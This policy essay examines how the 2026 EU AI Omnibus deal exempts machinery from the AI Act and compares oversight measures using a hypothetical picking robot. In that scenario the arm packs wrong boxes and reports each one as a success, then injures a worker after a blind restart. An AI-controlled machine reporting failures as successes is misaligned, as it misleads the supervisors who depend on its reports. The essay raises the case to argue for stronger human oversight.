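In 2026 the EU's institutions argued over whether machines with high-risk AI should have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly, in addition to those of the Machinery Regulation. Caroli (2026) recounts the negotiations in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*. The Parliament, which nine years earlier had wanted human control at all times, pressed to exempt all regulated products from the Act. Most member states had little sympathy for this, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied them and the Commission, and Germany won support from France and Italy. The negotiators exempted only machinery, one of twelve sectors.

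The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, which had led a joint letter from more than 50 industry associations, welcomed the deal. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) claims that manufacturers will no longer face "double conformity assessment", and that this will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. That figure is a maximum, and it is an interested party's estimate, drawing on a 2025 study published by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. Still, a large fixed cost would matter a great deal to a small manufacturer. €600,000 adds €60,000 to the cost of each robot for a company that makes ten a year, but only €600 for one that makes a thousand.

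"Double conformity assessment" is an exaggeration, however. In 2021 the European Commission planned a single assessment under the machinery rules, covering the whole machine, including its AI. Mahler describes the AI Act as working this way, with one procedure but two sets of requirements. Some requirements did overlap awkwardly. For example, both laws required records, but the Machinery Regulation required data on safety-related decisions to be available for a year, while the AI Act required event logs to be kept for at least six months. A company could have met both requirements by keeping all these records for a year. Separate duties on training data and quality management would have cost more, but they weren't duplicates.

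Those duties never took effect for machinery, so neither critics nor supporters can show whether they would have made machines safer or been worth the money. The saving is also uncertain, because the Commission must put corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which will bring back some of the cost.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) illustrates its objections in an article for Social Europe with a hypothetical forklift whose AI-supported emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The ETUC fears that the Commission will weaken the AI Act's safeguards when it transfers them, and that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component until such a brake no longer counts as one. It accepts that manufacturers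 may use the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but points out that a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

Some of this goes too far. The Machinery Regulation limits what self-evolving machines may do and requires them to record safety-related decisions, although the ETUC claims it contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The amended definition of a safety component also clearly includes a brake intended to protect people. There is still a real gap in the forklift example, because the records are only for the authorities. The driver and her safety representative could know no more than if there were no record.

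The legislators' deal would change the regulatory route for machinery but is meant to maintain equivalent protection of health and safety, according to Ahmadi and Haas (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing. Until specific standards exist, manufacturers must still assess risks according to the current state of technology. The delay also favours machinery less than it appears to, because high-risk AI in other regulated products doesn't have to comply until August 2028 either.

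The answer is less satisfactory on human supervision. Mahler noted in 2024 that the Machinery Regulation left other rules, including the AI Act, to determine how companies staff and manage the supervision of autonomous machines. Since the AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers appears to have lapsed for machinery, the ETUC has reason to worry even if no requirements are weakened in the transfer.

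### Would requiring an overseer help?

To compare what new rules might require, suppose a learned controller runs the arm in the bin-picking cell. Every six seconds, the arm takes a bag of accessories out of the bin and puts it in a box. A scanner stops the arm when someone comes near. A remote supervisor oversees this arm and forty others.

One night the company loads a new model. During the next eight-hour shift, the arm puts two bags in one of every fifty boxes, which makes 96 wrong boxes, and reports each as a success. In the afternoon it stops because of a torn bag. A worker reaches in from a side the scanner doesn't cover to remove the bag. The supervisor, who can't see her, restarts the arm, and it breaks her wrist.

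Enforcing existing law well might have prevented the injury, since a scanner that leaves one side of the bin unprotected is already unacceptable. The new rules have to do better than good enforcement would, or deal with the 96 boxes.

In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish two ways to regulate human control. Direct control lets a person override the machine, while indirect control relies on trust in the machine's performance. They found both in US policy on self-driving cars. Federal guidance no longer assumed a human driver, but some states required a safety driver.

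Requiring a human supervisor is a form of direct control, but that requirement alone would have changed nothing here because the cell already had a supervisor. She had the authority to stop the arm, but the software reported no errors. A better-trained supervisor might have asked someone on the floor before restarting the arm.

Ben Green makes a general argument of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. He argues that people are unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid answering for the harm. In the cell, the company might have been more hesitant to load an untested model overnight if it couldn't have pointed to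 the supervisor.

Green wrote about software that helps governments judge matters such as how risky a person is, and nobody may know for years whether those judgments were right. Many robot errors are easier to recognise. Anyone who opens the box can see two bags, and a nurse can read the label on a tray. His objection therefore applies better to a supervisor who must approve every grasp or prevent a collision than to one who has the time and information to find a mistake. Abolishing the duty wouldn't fix a flawed model, and it could leave nobody with the authority to switch the model off.

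Green proposes that an agency should have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public would then review this case before the agency could go ahead. Public review of every picking robot would be excessive, but the evidence requirement could work well in a factory.

### Testing the supervision before the robot starts

A rule could require a company to prove that its supervision works before it starts using a robot or a new model. In the cell, a trial run with planted double bags would do this. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor catches at least 90% of them, she would have to catch every one of n planted faults, where

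0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 29

If she missed one, the company would need 46 faults in total. 29 faults take less than four shifts at one an hour. She would probably fail because she has forty other arms to look after. The company would then have to install a scale or have someone check the boxes. The company could also put a dummy hand in the bin and ask her to restart the arm, which would show that she can't see that side.

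This rule would have changed more in the cell than any of the others. A company could weaken the test by choosing easy faults or running it on a day when the supervisor expects it, so an outside inspector should pick the faults. Repeating the test for every small software update would also be expensive, so the rule would need to specify which changes require a new test.

### Limits, recorders and the people on the floor

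Limits on where and how fast a robot may act don't depend on anyone's attention. If the arm had been unable to enter any area that the scanner doesn't cover, or had been required to move slowly whenever someone might be within reach, the worker's wrist probably wouldn't have been injured. Slowing every pick to give the supervisor more time would be far less useful. At nine seconds a pick instead of six, output would fall from 600 to 400 bags an hour, and the supervisor still couldn't watch forty-one arms.

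Limits on the task itself are harder to write. As Mahler points out, users often decide what a robot does and where, and they change their minds. A manufacturer can't foresee that a particular customer wants exactly one bag in each box. The customer could set that limit and enforce it with a scale, but then the rule would have to apply to the customer as well as the manufacturer.

Recorders would help after the injury. In 2017 the European Parliament wanted advanced robots to have a "black box" that records every transaction, including the logic behind the robot's decisions. A learned controller's logic may be impossible to record in a form that anyone can understand, but a recorder could still store the camera images, the commands and the model's version. In the cell, these records would show that the restart came from the supervisor's console and that her camera didn't show the worker,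 which could protect both women from unfair blame.

The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies proposed that if a log is missing, or the victim can't get reasonable access to it, the court should presume that whatever the log would have proved is true, unless the other side can show otherwise. A company would then gain nothing by failing to record. The EU's new product liability rules already let courts presume a defect when a manufacturer withholds evidence, but this may not apply if the manufacturer never recorded any.

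Incident reports could prevent later injuries, though not the first. If another factory had reported that the same model packed two bags of screws instead of one, the company could have kept its old model. But a duty to report only serious safety incidents would not cover this error, because it injures nobody. Companies are also unlikely to publish such errors voluntarily, so a confidential system that shares them among users of the same model seems more realistic than a public register.

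The cheapest proposal is to give workers a right to halt a machine without asking permission or losing pay. EU law already protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent danger, but a box that won't close poses no such danger. With a broader right, a packer who noticed a few bulging boxes in the morning could have stopped the arm and saved most of the 96. The worker who reached in could also have stopped it first, provided that nobody could restart it remotely. A needless two-minute stop would lose the company 20 picks. The right would do little in a factory with nobody on the floor, and it works only if managers don't punish people for using it.

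Licensing remote supervisors would guarantee a minimum of training. A good course would teach them to check for people before restarting an arm. The Parliament's resolution proposed model licences for designers and users, but these were part of an ethical charter, not an examination for people who run robots. Supervisors would have to retake any examination, preferably with simulated failures, because skills fade when people seldom use them. A licence also would not limit how many robots a supervisor oversees or provide a missing camera view. It might even make the supervisor easier to blame, since the company could point out that she was qualified.

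These proposals would need different kinds of law. The Commission could use its delegated act to require manufacturers to build in recorders and a way to test supervision by planting faults. National governments would have to limit how many robot arms one person supervises and give packers a right to stop the line, because the Commission couldn't easily use the act to do either.
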